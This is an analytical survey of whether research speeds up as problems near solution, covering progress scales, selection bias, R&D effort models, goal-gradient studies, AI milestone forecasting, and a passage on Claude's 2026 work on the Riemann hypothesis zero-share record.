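# Does research speed up as a problem nears its solution? Evidence from research histories and AI milestone forecasts

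## What "speeding up near the end" means and how it is measured

Whether research speeds up as a problem nears its solution affects any attempt to turn a judgement about how much work remains into a date. Suppose a field has worked on a problem for forty years and its members think they have done half the work. At the same pace, they need another forty years. They might need ten if research speeds up towards the end, or a century if the hardest obstacles come last.

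People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) are particularly interested in the answer. In *Possible Empirical Investigations* (2015), the forecasting research group AI Impacts listed studies it thought might be fairly cheap to carry out. One was to find past technological projects with clear long-term goals and estimate how long each took to reach its goal "to varying degrees". Enough of these histories would give forecasters a base rate from comparable past projects, showing how much of the total time such projects usually needed to get a tenth or half of the way. AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018) added a version specific to AI. For each intellectual skill at which machines have overtaken people, it proposed finding out how long machines took to reach average human skill, and how long they then took to become superhuman.

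In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson (2021) forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be developed, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson listed "what percentage of the way are we" among the difficult questions that a judgement-driven forecast has to face, and built a forecast that doesn't require an answer to it. But Davidson also allowed that someone who could measure both how far away AGI is and how fast research is approaching it might reasonably reach a different answer.

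### Terms

Completion is the event, such as a proof or reaching a target, that settles a problem under a criterion stated in advance. Without such a criterion, people can choose the completion date afterwards to suit their account. Medical statisticians share this concern. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction to the statistics of waiting times, advises researchers to define the event, state when observation starts and stops, and prefer an end-point that nobody can misclassify. Death from any cause, for example, is harder to misclassify than death from a particular disease.

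A progress measure is a number recorded over time to show how much of a problem is done, such as the share of the human genome that laboratories have sequenced. Some progress measures are proxies, which track a related quantity and need not reach their end value when the problem is solved. An example is the share of the zeta function's zeros that mathematicians have shown to obey the Riemann hypothesis.

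The yearly chance of solution is the probability that researchers will solve a problem during a given year if it was still open when the year began. Statisticians call it the hazard rate. Clark and colleagues illustrate four shapes it can take over time: constant, rising (as with the risk of death for leukaemia patients), falling (as with patients recovering from surgery), and rising before it falls. A constant yearly chance implies a fixed half-life, the time researchers take to solve half of a set of open problems. At 2% a year, the half-life is about 34 years. If the chance is constant, a problem that has been open for a century has the same expected remaining wait as one posed last week.

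Effort-adjusted progress is progress per unit of research input, such as researcher-years or computing, instead of per calendar year. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues use a version they call research productivity, which is the growth rate of whatever a field is trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers.

### Three different claims

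"Research speeds up near the end" can mean that the measured distance to a solution shrinks faster, that the yearly chance of a solution rises, or that more effort goes into the problem. People often confuse these because in many stories all three happen together, but they don't have to.

Suppose five mathematicians work full time on a conjecture about all whole numbers and measure progress by how many of the first million numbers they have checked by computer. As their program improves, they check 10,000 numbers in the first year, 30,000 in the second and 90,000 in the third. The remaining distance shrinks faster each year, but the team stays the same size, and the chance of a proof can stay at 2% a year because no amount of checking proves a statement about infinitely many numbers.

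Suppose instead that the same five people have a list of ten methods, exactly one of which works, and no way of telling which. They try one a year. Their chance of success is 1 in 10 in the first year. If they keep failing, it rises to 1 in 9 in the second year, 1 in 2 in the ninth, and certainty in the tenth. The yearly chance rises even though the team works at a constant pace and nobody has joined.

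Finally, suppose the team doubles every year, but the newcomers mostly repeat one another's work. Effort rises, while the count of checked numbers grows by a steady 10,000 a year and the chance of a proof stays at 2%.

Computer chips come close to this last case. Bloom and colleagues found that the density of transistors on a chip grew steadily, by around 35% a year, for nearly half a century. Over the same period, the number of researchers needed for each doubling rose more than 18-fold. Effort-adjusted progress therefore fell by an average of about 6.8% a year.

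### The choice of scale

Even the claim about distance has no definite meaning until someone picks a scale. The table follows two imaginary projects. In one, the share complete starts at 1% and doubles every year. In the other, a system's error rate starts at 100% and halves every year.

| Year | Share complete (doubles yearly) | Gain in points | Success rate (error halves yearly) | Gain in points |
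|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | 0% | – |
| 1 | 2% | 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 4% | 2 | 75% | 25 |
| 3 | 8% | 4 | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 16% | 8 | 93.8% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 32% | 16 | 96.9% | 3.1 |
| 6 | 64% | 32 | 98.4% | 1.6 |

The doubling project finishes after about 6.6 years. Halfway through that time it is only 10% complete, and it covers the last half of the distance in the final year. On a chart of percentage points, it appears to speed up sharply, while the error-halving project appears to slow almost to a stop. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios, the first project's share complete and the second's error rate are both straight lines, because each changes by the same ratio every year. Which description is right depends on what a percentage point, or a doubling, is worth to the person asking.

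The chip figures also depend on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the work of Bloom and colleagues, objects to treating each doubling as an equal unit of progress. It counted 25 doublings since the early 1970s, so the next one would add about 32 million times as much density as the first did. Measured by added density, each researcher now achieves more than a million times as much as a researcher did then, even after the 18-fold increase in staff. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge the convention, saying that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

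Lewis (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, which compares two popular charts. The first shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many different tests, and it rises in a fairly straight line. The second shows time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR publishes, and it rises exponentially. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Lewis argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis, and that a unit on either axis does not represent a fixed amount of capability.

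Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, agrees about most tests. A typical test mixes different kinds of questions, and the designer's choice of questions stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that AI is halfway to anything. Lizka is less concerned about time horizons, because hours of human work are a quantity that exists outside the test. That seems right, but equal increases in time horizon still might not be equal steps in ability. Lewis points out that if time horizons were proportional to capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI before it.

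A workable approach is to state the scale before looking for a speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used the logarithm of time horizons, so steady doubling counted as a constant pace and only a shrinking doubling time counted as acceleration. By this stricter standard, time horizons had still accelerated, as had two of the three other measures it examined.

### S-curves and the log-odds scale

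Many quantities that have a ceiling follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it nears the top. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, set out the most common form, the logistic curve. If $y$ is the current level, $L$ the ceiling and $k$ a growth rate, the level changes at the rate

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right).$$

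While $y$ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As $y$ approaches $L$, the bracket shrinks towards zero and so does growth. The curve is steepest when $y$ is half the ceiling $L$.

The log-odds scale turns this curve into a straight line. It plots $\ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$, the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate $p$ to the failure rate. Success rates of 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are about one unit apart on this scale. A move from 88% to 95% therefore counts for as much as a move from 50% to 73%, because the scale stretches both ends of the percentage range. A project that starts at 1% and doubles its odds every year reaches 39% in year six, 56% in year seven, 91% in year ten and 98% in year twelve. Its early progress resembles that of the doubling project in the table, and its later progress resembles that of the error-halving project.

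The choice between a logarithmic scale and log-odds, both reasonable, can also change whether a project appears to speed up near its end. The doubling project advances steadily on an ordinary logarithmic scale but accelerates on the log-odds scale. Its yearly step in log-odds is about 0.7 for the first few years and 1.3 between years five and six, and the step grows without limit as the share nears 100%.

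Fitting an S-curve to the first part of a project usually fails to predict the rest, and Sandberg and colleagues show why. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the midpoint. In one of their examples, growth is exactly exponential until it reaches half the ceiling and then slows. An observer who saw only the exponential phase could not tell a low ceiling from a high one, even with unlimited, error-free data. In practice, fitted curves tend to place the turning point close to the present. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used a related bell-shaped curve to predict that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. His forecast failed, as did many later forecasts of an imminent peak.

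If a project has a stated goal, its ceiling is 100% by definition, but knowing the ceiling isn't enough to forecast when the project will finish. Sandberg and colleagues also draw curves that share a ceiling and match exactly up to the midpoint, then approach the ceiling at very different speeds. The first half of a project's record may therefore give no information about how long the second half will take. Forecasters would have to learn any general pattern from other projects that have already finished.

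### Selection, thresholds and calendar time

Nobody can say what fraction of the total time an open problem has used up, so histories of "the last 10%" cover only solved problems. The resulting bias can be large. Suppose mathematicians pose 100 problems in the same year, each with a constant 2% yearly chance of being solved. After fifty years they will have solved about 64 of them, in an average of 21 years, but the average wait for all such problems, including those still unsolved, is fifty years. A historian who studies only the solved ones will think such problems take less than half as long as they do.

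Medical researchers often face this problem, because many patients are still alive when a study closes. Clark and colleagues describe how an unfinished case can stay in the calculation as "at least this long", which statisticians call censoring. This works only if cases that are no longer tracked have the same prospects as those that remain. That is doubtful in research, where people may stop tracking a problem because it looks hopeless. Censoring also doesn't correct for how the problems on the list were chosen, and AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) limits its result to conjectures that people remember as notable.

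Selection also affects the shape of a history. Every record of a solved problem ends in the year of the solution. Even if the chance of a solution is the same every year and there are no warning signs, the record shows decades without progress and then a sudden solution. Hindsight may also affect the choice of progress measure, since a historian who knows which approach succeeded will naturally chart that approach and leave out the ones that stalled.

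Pass/fail measures cause a different kind of illusion, making steady improvement look as if it is speeding up. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use this effect to explain abilities that seem to be absent in small language models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability $p$, and the test requires all $L$ digits to be right, the chance of passing is roughly $p^L$. For a five-digit answer, raising $p$ from 50% to 90% in steps of ten points lifts the pass rate from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and 59%.

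They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models with multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of wholly correct answers, scores rose smoothly instead of jumping. When they added more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to solve the problems did slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the sudden jumps that others had reported appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

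*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, in which a pass/fail test measures the probability that some underlying score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the average score rises by one unit a year, individual attempts follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of one unit, and the threshold is three units above the starting average. The yearly pass rates are then 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. They form an S-curve, rising fastest in the middle and slowing near the top, even though the average score rises at a constant rate.

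Scoring rules don't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that results on two large multiple-choice exams stayed flat until a model's prediction error on its training text fell below a certain level, and then improved. The turning point remained under two continuous measures, one of which Schaeffer and colleagues had used. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps and leave others. So it is worth checking an apparent discontinuity, a single advance equal to many years of progress at the earlier trend, with a finer measure before explaining or dismissing it. Completion is also often pass/fail. A proof with one gap is incomplete, so a forecaster who wants the date of the proof has to predict when the last gap will close,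 even if the underlying progress is smooth.

Measuring progress against calendar time hides growth in effort. If a field doubles its staff every year and each person contributes the same amount, progress per year doubles too, although the problem has not become any easier. The acceleration lasts only as long as the hiring. Davidson's forecast shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Its method treats the years without AGI as a run of failed attempts and estimates how likely future attempts are to succeed. When each calendar year counted as one attempt, the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that an attempt can instead be a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, or in the largest amount of computing that anyone has used to develop an AI system. The estimate was 8% when attempts were counted in researcher-years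 and 15% when they were counted in computing, because both inputs were growing quickly and so the same period contained many more attempts. Part of the gap for computing comes from a separate assumption that serious attempts may have begun much later than 1956.

### What each kind of evidence can test

No single kind of evidence bears on all three claims, so the table shows what each kind can test. Multiple discovery, in the fourth row, means that two or more teams independently reach the same result at about the same time.

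| Evidence | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models of research effort | How pace and yearly chance would respond to more effort | Results follow from the assumptions |
| Histories of single problems | Whether the measured distance closed faster, per year or per unit of effort | Solved cases only; choice of scale |
| Solution times across many problems | Whether the yearly chance rises or falls as a problem ages | No measure of distance; forgotten problems are missing |
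| Attempts, papers and rival teams | Whether effort rose before a solution, and whether multiple discovery became likelier | Busy fields also produce papers without solutions |
| Researchers' own judgements | Whether people close to a problem can tell that a solution is near | Hindsight; vague wording |
| AI performance data | Whether gains speed up or slow down near human level or the top of a test | Pass/fail scoring; tests that are only proxies |
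| Past forecasts of AI milestones | Whether extrapolation put dates too early or too late | Unclear completion criteria; many open forecasts |

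## Economic and probability models of research effort and progress

Since the early 1970s, economists have studied how a funder should spread spending over a research project. Their models are mainly relevant to the claim that effort increases near the end, although effort also affects the pace of the work and the chance of solving the problem each year. Probability models usually hold effort fixed, so any change of pace must come from how the problem divides into parts. The two approaches often give opposite answers.

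### A single funder

*Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, working paper 1985, journal article 1986) begins with a firm that knows exactly how much work its project requires. The firm must cover a distance $L$ to win a prize $W$, and it earns nothing if it stops short. Spending at a rate $c$ moves it forward at speed $f(c)$, with diminishing returns, so doubling the spending less than doubles the speed. The firm discounts future money at a yearly rate $r$.

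Discounting is a reason to postpone spending, since a dollar paid later costs less in today's money. Diminishing returns are a reason not to postpone too much, since a last-minute rush buys little extra speed per dollar. Under the best plan, the firm could not gain by moving a dollar of spending from one year to another:

$$f'(c_t) = \frac{e^{-rt}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $f'(c_t)$ is the extra speed that one more dollar buys at time $t$, and $\lambda$ is the cost, in today's money, of travelling one unit further. The right-hand side shrinks at rate $r$, so the firm accepts less extra speed for its last dollar each year and therefore spends more. If $r$ is zero, spending stays constant.

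The same result follows from the value of the unfinished project, which is the discounted prize minus the discounted cost of the remaining work. Each step forward brings the prize closer in time and reduces the remaining cost. The project's value therefore rises, which justifies spending more to finish it sooner.

Suppose that speed is the square root of spending, the discount rate is 5% and the prize is worth 100 million dollars. The firm's best plan is then to spend 1.8 million dollars a year ten years before the finish, rising to 5 million a year at the finish. If the project takes ten years in total, the first half of the distance takes 5.6 years and the second half 4.4. The speed-up is fairly mild even though annual spending nearly triples. Effort-adjusted progress, the distance covered per dollar, falls by 39% over the ten years.

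Researchers rarely know how much work remains, so Grossman and Shapiro also model projects where the total is unknown. The best plan then depends on what the team learns from failure. If each unsuccessful step makes the next one more likely to succeed, as when a team works through a fixed list of methods, spending should still rise. If the chance of success is the same at every step, the team learns nothing from failure and spending should stay constant.

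Failure can also make success look less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an approach can work at all, and that a workable approach has a 20% chance of succeeding each year. The chance of success is 10% in the first year, but after five years of failure the chance for the next year is only about 5%, because the approach now looks much less likely to be workable. A firm in this position may cut its spending or give up. A single disappointing experiment can also cause an abrupt cut. If the prize lies at one of two known points, the best plan is to increase spending on the way to the first point, cut it if the prize isn't there, and then increase it again on the way to the second.

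In the last version of the model, the firm has to complete several equally difficult tasks in sequence, and each takes a random amount of time. Grossman and Shapiro prove that the firm should work harder on each task than on the one before. For example, if there are five tasks, the discount rate is 5%, costs rise with the square of the success rate, and the prize is large enough that the last task takes two years on average, then the first task takes 3.2 years on average. Yearly spending is 2.6 times as high on the last task as on the first.

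All these increases depend on discounting and are small in short projects. If the project in the square-root example took two years instead of ten, spending would rise by only 22%. Grossman and Shapiro suggest that the known-distance result may describe conventional investment better than research.

### Stopping or continuing

Some funders cannot adjust the rate of spending and can only decide whether to pay for a project's next stage. Roberts and Weitzman (1981) model this choice in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*. The funder pays for the stages one at a time, in a fixed order, and receives a benefit only after the last one. Nobody knows at the start how large the benefit will be, but each stage reveals more about it.

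Money already spent doesn't affect whether a project is worth finishing, because the funder cannot recover it either way. This favours projects near their end. A project that will certainly cost 100 and yield 80 is not worth starting. But if a funder who expected a larger benefit has already paid 50, and then learns that the benefit will be 80, finishing is still worthwhile because it costs only another 50.

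Uncertainty makes continuing more attractive still, because the funder can pay for one more stage, see what it reveals and stop if the news is bad. Let $C$ be the expected cost of the remaining work, $\mu$ the benefit that the funder currently expects and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that estimate. Roberts and Weitzman assume that the uncertainty follows a bell curve and that $\sigma$ shrinks in proportion to $C$ as the project advances. The funder should then continue if

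$$C \le E\left[\,Y \mid Y \ge \mu\,\right],$$

where $Y$ is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the right-hand side is its average over the cases in which it is at least $\mu$. With no uncertainty, the expected benefit has to cover the whole remaining cost. When $\sigma$ equals $C$, it needs to cover only about 30%. When $\sigma$ is more than about 1.25 times $C$, continuing can be right even if the expected benefit is below zero.

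The threshold for continuing is therefore 30 when the remaining cost and the standard deviation are both 100, and 15 once both have fallen to 50. A project whose expected benefit stays at 40 exceeds the threshold by a growing margin. The rule can justify continuing a nearly finished project, but it doesn't affect how fast the work goes.

Roberts and Weitzman also consider funders who can choose the order of the stages. These funders should start with the stages that resolve the most uncertainty per dollar, so that they can abandon a bad project cheaply. That would put the riskiest work early and the predictable work last. In much of science, though, researchers can't choose the order, because they can't attempt a step until they have the results it depends on.

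### Races between rivals

Competition gives a funder another reason to change its effort. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) model two competitors whose progress depends partly on chance. The leader makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap between the competitors narrows.

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro 1985; journal version 1987) models a race between two firms with two equally difficult stages, in which the first firm to complete both takes the whole prize. Breakthroughs come at random, but more often to a firm that spends more, and each firm knows at once when its rival completes a stage. As in the one-dimensional race of Harris and Vickers, the leader works harder than the follower. If the follower catches up, both firms increase their effort, because the former leader has more to lose and the former follower has more to win.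 Each firm also responds to the other's extra effort by adding more of its own.

How effort changes when one firm first pulls ahead is harder to predict. Being closer to the prize gives the new leader a reason to work harder, but a discouraged rival may give it a reason to relax. In most of the simulations in which both firms stayed in the race, the leader sped up. The follower never sped up, and in some simulations it dropped out.

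The table shows the solution to their equations for one case, with a 5% discount rate, no fixed costs, costs that rise with the square of the success rate, and a prize set so that a firm without a rival would take two years on average to finish the last stage. Each time is the average needed to finish the current stage at the current level of effort.

| Position | Firm A | Firm B | Total spending per year (start = 1) |
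|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the first stage | 11 months | 11 months | 1.0 |
| A in the last stage, B in the first | 10 months | 16 months | 0.9 |
| Both in the last stage | 6 months | 6 months | 3.5 |

A firm without a rival would take 27 months to finish the first stage and 24 to finish the last, so in this case rivalry changes effort far more than discounting does. But the large increase comes only if the follower catches up. If A wins while B is still in the first stage, total spending is slightly lower near the end than at the start. Grossman and Shapiro also construct an example without discounting in which both firms speed up after the first breakthrough, each because the other does.

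Chance matters a great deal in models of research races. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that when effort produces progress with certainty, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) concludes that a follower with no chance of jumping ahead should drop out, even if it is almost level with the leader. Research is uncertain enough that followers usually have some chance of doing so. A more serious problem with applying these models is that they assume rivals can see each other's progress. Two teams that keep their partial results secret may be level in the last stage without knowing it, and then neither has a reason to speed up.

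### Rats and loyalty cards

The economic models describe what a calculating funder should do, while psychologists have tested whether animals and people actually work harder near a goal. The behaviourist Clark Hull proposed in 1932 that they do, and called the pattern a goal gradient. *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected* (Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng, 2006) describes Hull's 1934 experiment, which used electrical contacts to time rats over each six-foot section of a straight runway with food at the end. The rats ran faster as they approached the food. A 20-foot runway produced much the same pattern as a 40-foot one, compressed into half the length, which suggests that speed depended more on the share of the distance remaining than on the number of feet.

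Kivetz and colleagues looked for the same effect in customers of a university café, who earned a free coffee after buying ten. The researchers used numbered stamps to date nearly 10,000 purchases on 949 completed cards. The average wait between purchases fell by 0.7 days, or 20%, from the first interval on the card to the last. Habit could have produced a similar trend, so the researchers followed 110 customers who went on to a second card. These customers slowed down after collecting the free coffee and then sped up again towards the next one.

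Customers in two comparison groups did not speed up. The researchers paid 42 customers a fixed sum for taking part and gave them cards that they couldn't exchange for a coffee. Their purchases slowed down as the cards filled. The researchers also bought back 73 unfinished cards from ordinary members of the scheme, who had not sped up on the way to the reward either.

Someone who looked only at completed cards would therefore have concluded that customers in general speed up. Histories of solved problems have the same selection problem. In a second scheme, people earned a gift certificate by rating 51 songs online. Again, the finishers sped up, while the 36 abandoned attempts showed signs of slowing down.

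Another experiment at the café separated real progress from apparent progress. The researchers gave 108 customers either an empty ten-stamp card or a twelve-stamp card with two stamps already on it, so both groups had to buy ten coffees. Customers with the two free stamps took 12.7 days on average, and the others took 15.6. Discounting cannot easily explain the difference, because the reward was equally far away for both groups.

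Later evidence is favourable but indirect. *Impatient to Receive or Impatient to Achieve*, a draft paper by Jang, Urminsky and Goswami (2023), reports that early laboratory studies, including one that measured how fast people walked towards food or money, found no goal gradient in people. Later studies did find one, for example in physical exercise with a visible goal and in users of online forums working towards badges. Jang and colleagues also warn that many studies confuse a wish to finish with a wish to have the reward sooner. *Goals as Reference Points*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a successful 2024 replication of a related 1999 study, in which participants were more willing to make an effort for near goals than for distant ones. The replication supports the general idea, but it didn't repeat the café experiment.

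It is doubtful how far these findings apply to research. A café customer knows how many stamps remain, the tenth coffee is as easy to buy as the first, and the reward is certain. A mathematician may not know whether a proof needs one more lemma or fifty more years of work. The head-start result suggests that researchers who believe they are close may work harder, whether or not a solution is near. Even then, an effect of 20% is small compared with how much a field can increase its staff by hiring.

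### Subproblems in parallel

The next model leaves out the funder, the rivals and the psychology. In it, a project consists of ten independent subproblems, all of which researchers must solve. A separate team works on each subproblem from the start. Each subproblem has the same constant chance of being solved per unit of time, so solution times are exponentially distributed with mean $m$.

While all ten subproblems are open, ten teams each have a chance of finishing, so the first solution arrives after an average of $m/10$. Nine teams remain, and because past work doesn't shorten the expected wait when the chance is constant, the next solution takes an average of $m/9$. This continues until one team is left, and that team takes an average of $m$. The average total is

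$$m\left(\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{9}+\cdots+\frac{1}{2}+1\right) \approx 2.93\,m.$$

The last subproblem therefore accounts for $1/2.93$, or 34%, of the average total time, even though it is no harder than the others. The first five account for only 22%. If each subproblem takes ten years on average, the project will be half done after about six and a half years, 90% done after about 19, and finished after about 29. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first half would predict completion far too early.

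Although the number of solved subproblems grows more slowly over time, the chance of completing the whole project in a given year, if it is still unfinished, rises. In the same ten-year example, this chance is about 0.7% in the eleventh year and about 7.7% in the thirty-first. It levels off at just under 10%, the yearly chance of solving a single remaining subproblem.

The slowdown depends on teams not moving to other subproblems when they finish their own. If they could move, and doubling the staff doubled the chance of success, every gap would average $m/10$, so the project would advance at a steady pace and finish after ten years on average. Real projects probably fall in between, since ten teams working on the last lemma are unlikely to be ten times as fast as one.

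### Hard steps in sequence

A second probability model puts the parts in sequence, so researchers must finish each step before they begin the next. Suppose there are $k$ steps, each with a constant chance of success per unit of time, and the average times to complete them, $m_1, m_2, \ldots, m_k$, are all much longer than some period $T$. Most such projects will be unfinished by time $T$, and the model is used to study the few that are finished.

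The physicist Brandon Carter in 1983 and the economist Robin Hanson in 1998 applied this reasoning to the evolution of intelligent life. The reasoning implies that every gap in the finished cases has the same average length, $T/(k+1)$, even if some steps are far harder than others.

The derivation is short. The probability density for the steps taking times $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_k$ is

$$\frac{e^{-t_1/m_1}}{m_1}\times\cdots\times\frac{e^{-t_k/m_k}}{m_k} \approx \frac{1}{m_1 m_2\cdots m_k}.$$

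The approximation holds because every $t$ is at most $T$, which is much shorter than every $m$, so each exponential term is close to 1. The right-hand side doesn't contain the times, so among the finished cases, every way of fitting the steps into the period is about equally likely. The $k$ completion dates behave like $k$ points dropped at random on a line of length $T$. They cut the line into $k+1$ pieces that have the same average length, including the piece that represents the time left over after the last step.

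Difficulty affects only how many problems are solved in the available time. If a problem has two steps that take 1,000 and 10,000 years on average, the chance of solving it within a century is about one in 2,000. In the solved cases, each step takes about 33 years on average, even though the second is ten times as hard, and about 33 years are left over.

In these solved cases the pace looks steady, with the second half of the problem taking about as long as the first. But for an open problem with the first step done, the remaining wait still averages 10,000 years, so a historian who extrapolated from the solved cases would badly underestimate it. Looking only at solved problems also hides how hard their last step was.

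An observer who can't see when the first step is finished would initially put the chance of completion in the coming year at almost zero, because two unlikely things have to happen. That chance then rises roughly in proportion to the time elapsed, as the first step becomes more likely to be done, and about three-quarters of the century's solutions arrive in its second half. But once researchers are known to have reached the last step, the yearly chance stays constant.

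The result applies only to steps that are hard relative to the period. A step that takes one year on average will still take about a year. The result also assumes constant effort. If the number of researchers grows, the average gaps are still equal in researcher-years, but the later ones take less calendar time.

### Predictions for the three claims

The table sets out what each model predicts as a problem nears completion.

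| Model | Measured distance closes faster | Yearly chance of solution rises | More effort arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder, known distance | Yes, with discounting | Not applicable, as the finish date is known | Yes, with discounting |
| One funder, unknown distance | Only if spending rises | Depends on what failure reveals | Depends on what failure reveals |
| One funder, equal tasks in sequence | Yes, with discounting | Yes, since it is zero until the last task begins | Yes, with discounting |
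| Staged funding | No prediction | No prediction | Only that funding may continue |
| Two-firm race | Yes, if both firms reach the last stage | Highest when both are in the last stage | Yes if they are level, but it can fall when one leads |
| Goal gradient | Yes, among those who finish | No prediction | Yes, among those who finish |
| Subproblems in parallel | No, it slows down | Yes, up to a limit | Fixed by assumption |
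| Hard steps in sequence | No, the pace is steady in solved cases | Yes, until the last step begins | Fixed by assumption |

In all of these models, a given piece of work is equally difficult throughout the project. If early results give researchers better tools for later stages, as could happen with AI that does AI research, progress could speed up even without discounting, rivals or new staff.

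## Mathematical problems with a recorded measure of progress

A few mathematical problems have a published measure of progress that researchers have been improving for decades. Each improvement has a date and a proof, so these problems offer a fairly clean test of whether the measured distance to a solution shrinks faster near the end. Two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and the exponent of matrix multiplication, were solved in November 2026, after long periods of little improvement in their records.

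### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function turns one complex number into another, and the points where its value is zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Apart from a simple family that mathematicians fully understand, all of its zeros have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann wrote that these zeros very probably all have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them on a vertical line called the critical line.

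The best-known measure of progress is the share of zeros that mathematicians have proved to lie on this line. This is the proportion guaranteed among all zeros up to some height, as that height grows without end. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026), written by Anthropic's language model, gives the history of the record. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, which does not rule out a share of 0%. Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that the share is above 0%, without working out how far above.

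| Year | Result by | Share proved | Gain in points | Years since previous result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Selberg | Above 0%, no figure | – | – |
| 1974 | Levinson | 33.3% | – | 32 |
| 1989 | Conrey | 40% | 6.7 | 15 |
| 2020 | Pratt, Robles, Zaharescu and Zeindler | 41.7% | 1.7 | 31 |
| August 2026 | Claude | 67.25% | 25.6 | 6 |
| November 2026 | Alpöge and Claude | All zeros | 32.8 | 0.3 |

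In 1974, Norman Levinson used a new and direct method to prove that at least a third of the zeros lie on the critical line. Every record from then until 2020 used a refinement of his method. Over those 46 years, the refinements added only 8.3 percentage points, most of them in the first fifteen years. Claude's result then added 25.6 points at once, a gain that would have taken about 140 years at the average pace from 1974 to 2020.

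That result was a by-product of work on the hypothesis itself. According to Anthropic, its employee Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis, and the model tried 650 ideas without success. On the second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (separate copies of the model working on assigned tasks).

Most of the second attempt failed too. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude compiled from its logs, classes 30 of the 60 launches as attempts on the hypothesis that were refuted, closed or left unused. In each of these, the first substantial step turned out to be a disguised form of a known equivalent of the hypothesis. About 21 hours in, Sumner asked for more ideas, and one new idea was to bound the number of zeros off the line by counting the negative eigenvalues of a certain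 matrix. The matrix had none, so the idea didn't work for that purpose, but the positive eigenvalues gave a lower bound of one half for the share of zeros on the line. Another subagent raised this bound to two thirds after spending three hours on the central inequality and eleven minutes applying it.

The argument could go hardly any further. It builds a matrix from information about the primes. Each zero on the critical line contributes a positive direction to this matrix, while each mirror-image pair of zeros off the line contributes one positive and one negative direction. Nobody can read off these contributions one by one, but the primes determine the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of their squares. An inequality from linear algebra converts the two totals into a guaranteed share of zeros on the line:

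$$H(\lambda) = 2 - \frac{1}{\lambda} - \frac{\lambda}{3}.$$

Here $\lambda$ describes how far into the primes the calculation reaches. At $\lambda = 0.8$ the guaranteed share is 48%, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is two thirds. A better choice of test functions raises the share at $\lambda = 1$ to 67.25%. Extending the calculation beyond $\lambda = 1$ requires facts about the spacing of pairs of primes that nobody had proved.

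Claude also worked out the limit of any argument that uses only this type of data with $\lambda \le 1$. Such data cannot rule out arrangements in which only 68.185% of the zeros are simple (occur once each). The argument counts simple zeros on the line, so its result could improve by less than one percentage point. Reaching 80% the same way would have required data up to about $\lambda = 1.26$, and reaching 90% would have required data up to about $\lambda = 1.70$.

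Even a share of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because the share is a limit and can equal 100% while infinitely many zeros lie off the line, as long as they become rare enough. The facts about the zeta function that the argument uses also hold for some related functions that do have zeros off the line, so those facts alone cannot prove the hypothesis. Anthropic wrote in August that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, and they did not. The share of zeros is a proxy for progress, and it stood at 67% when the proof was found.

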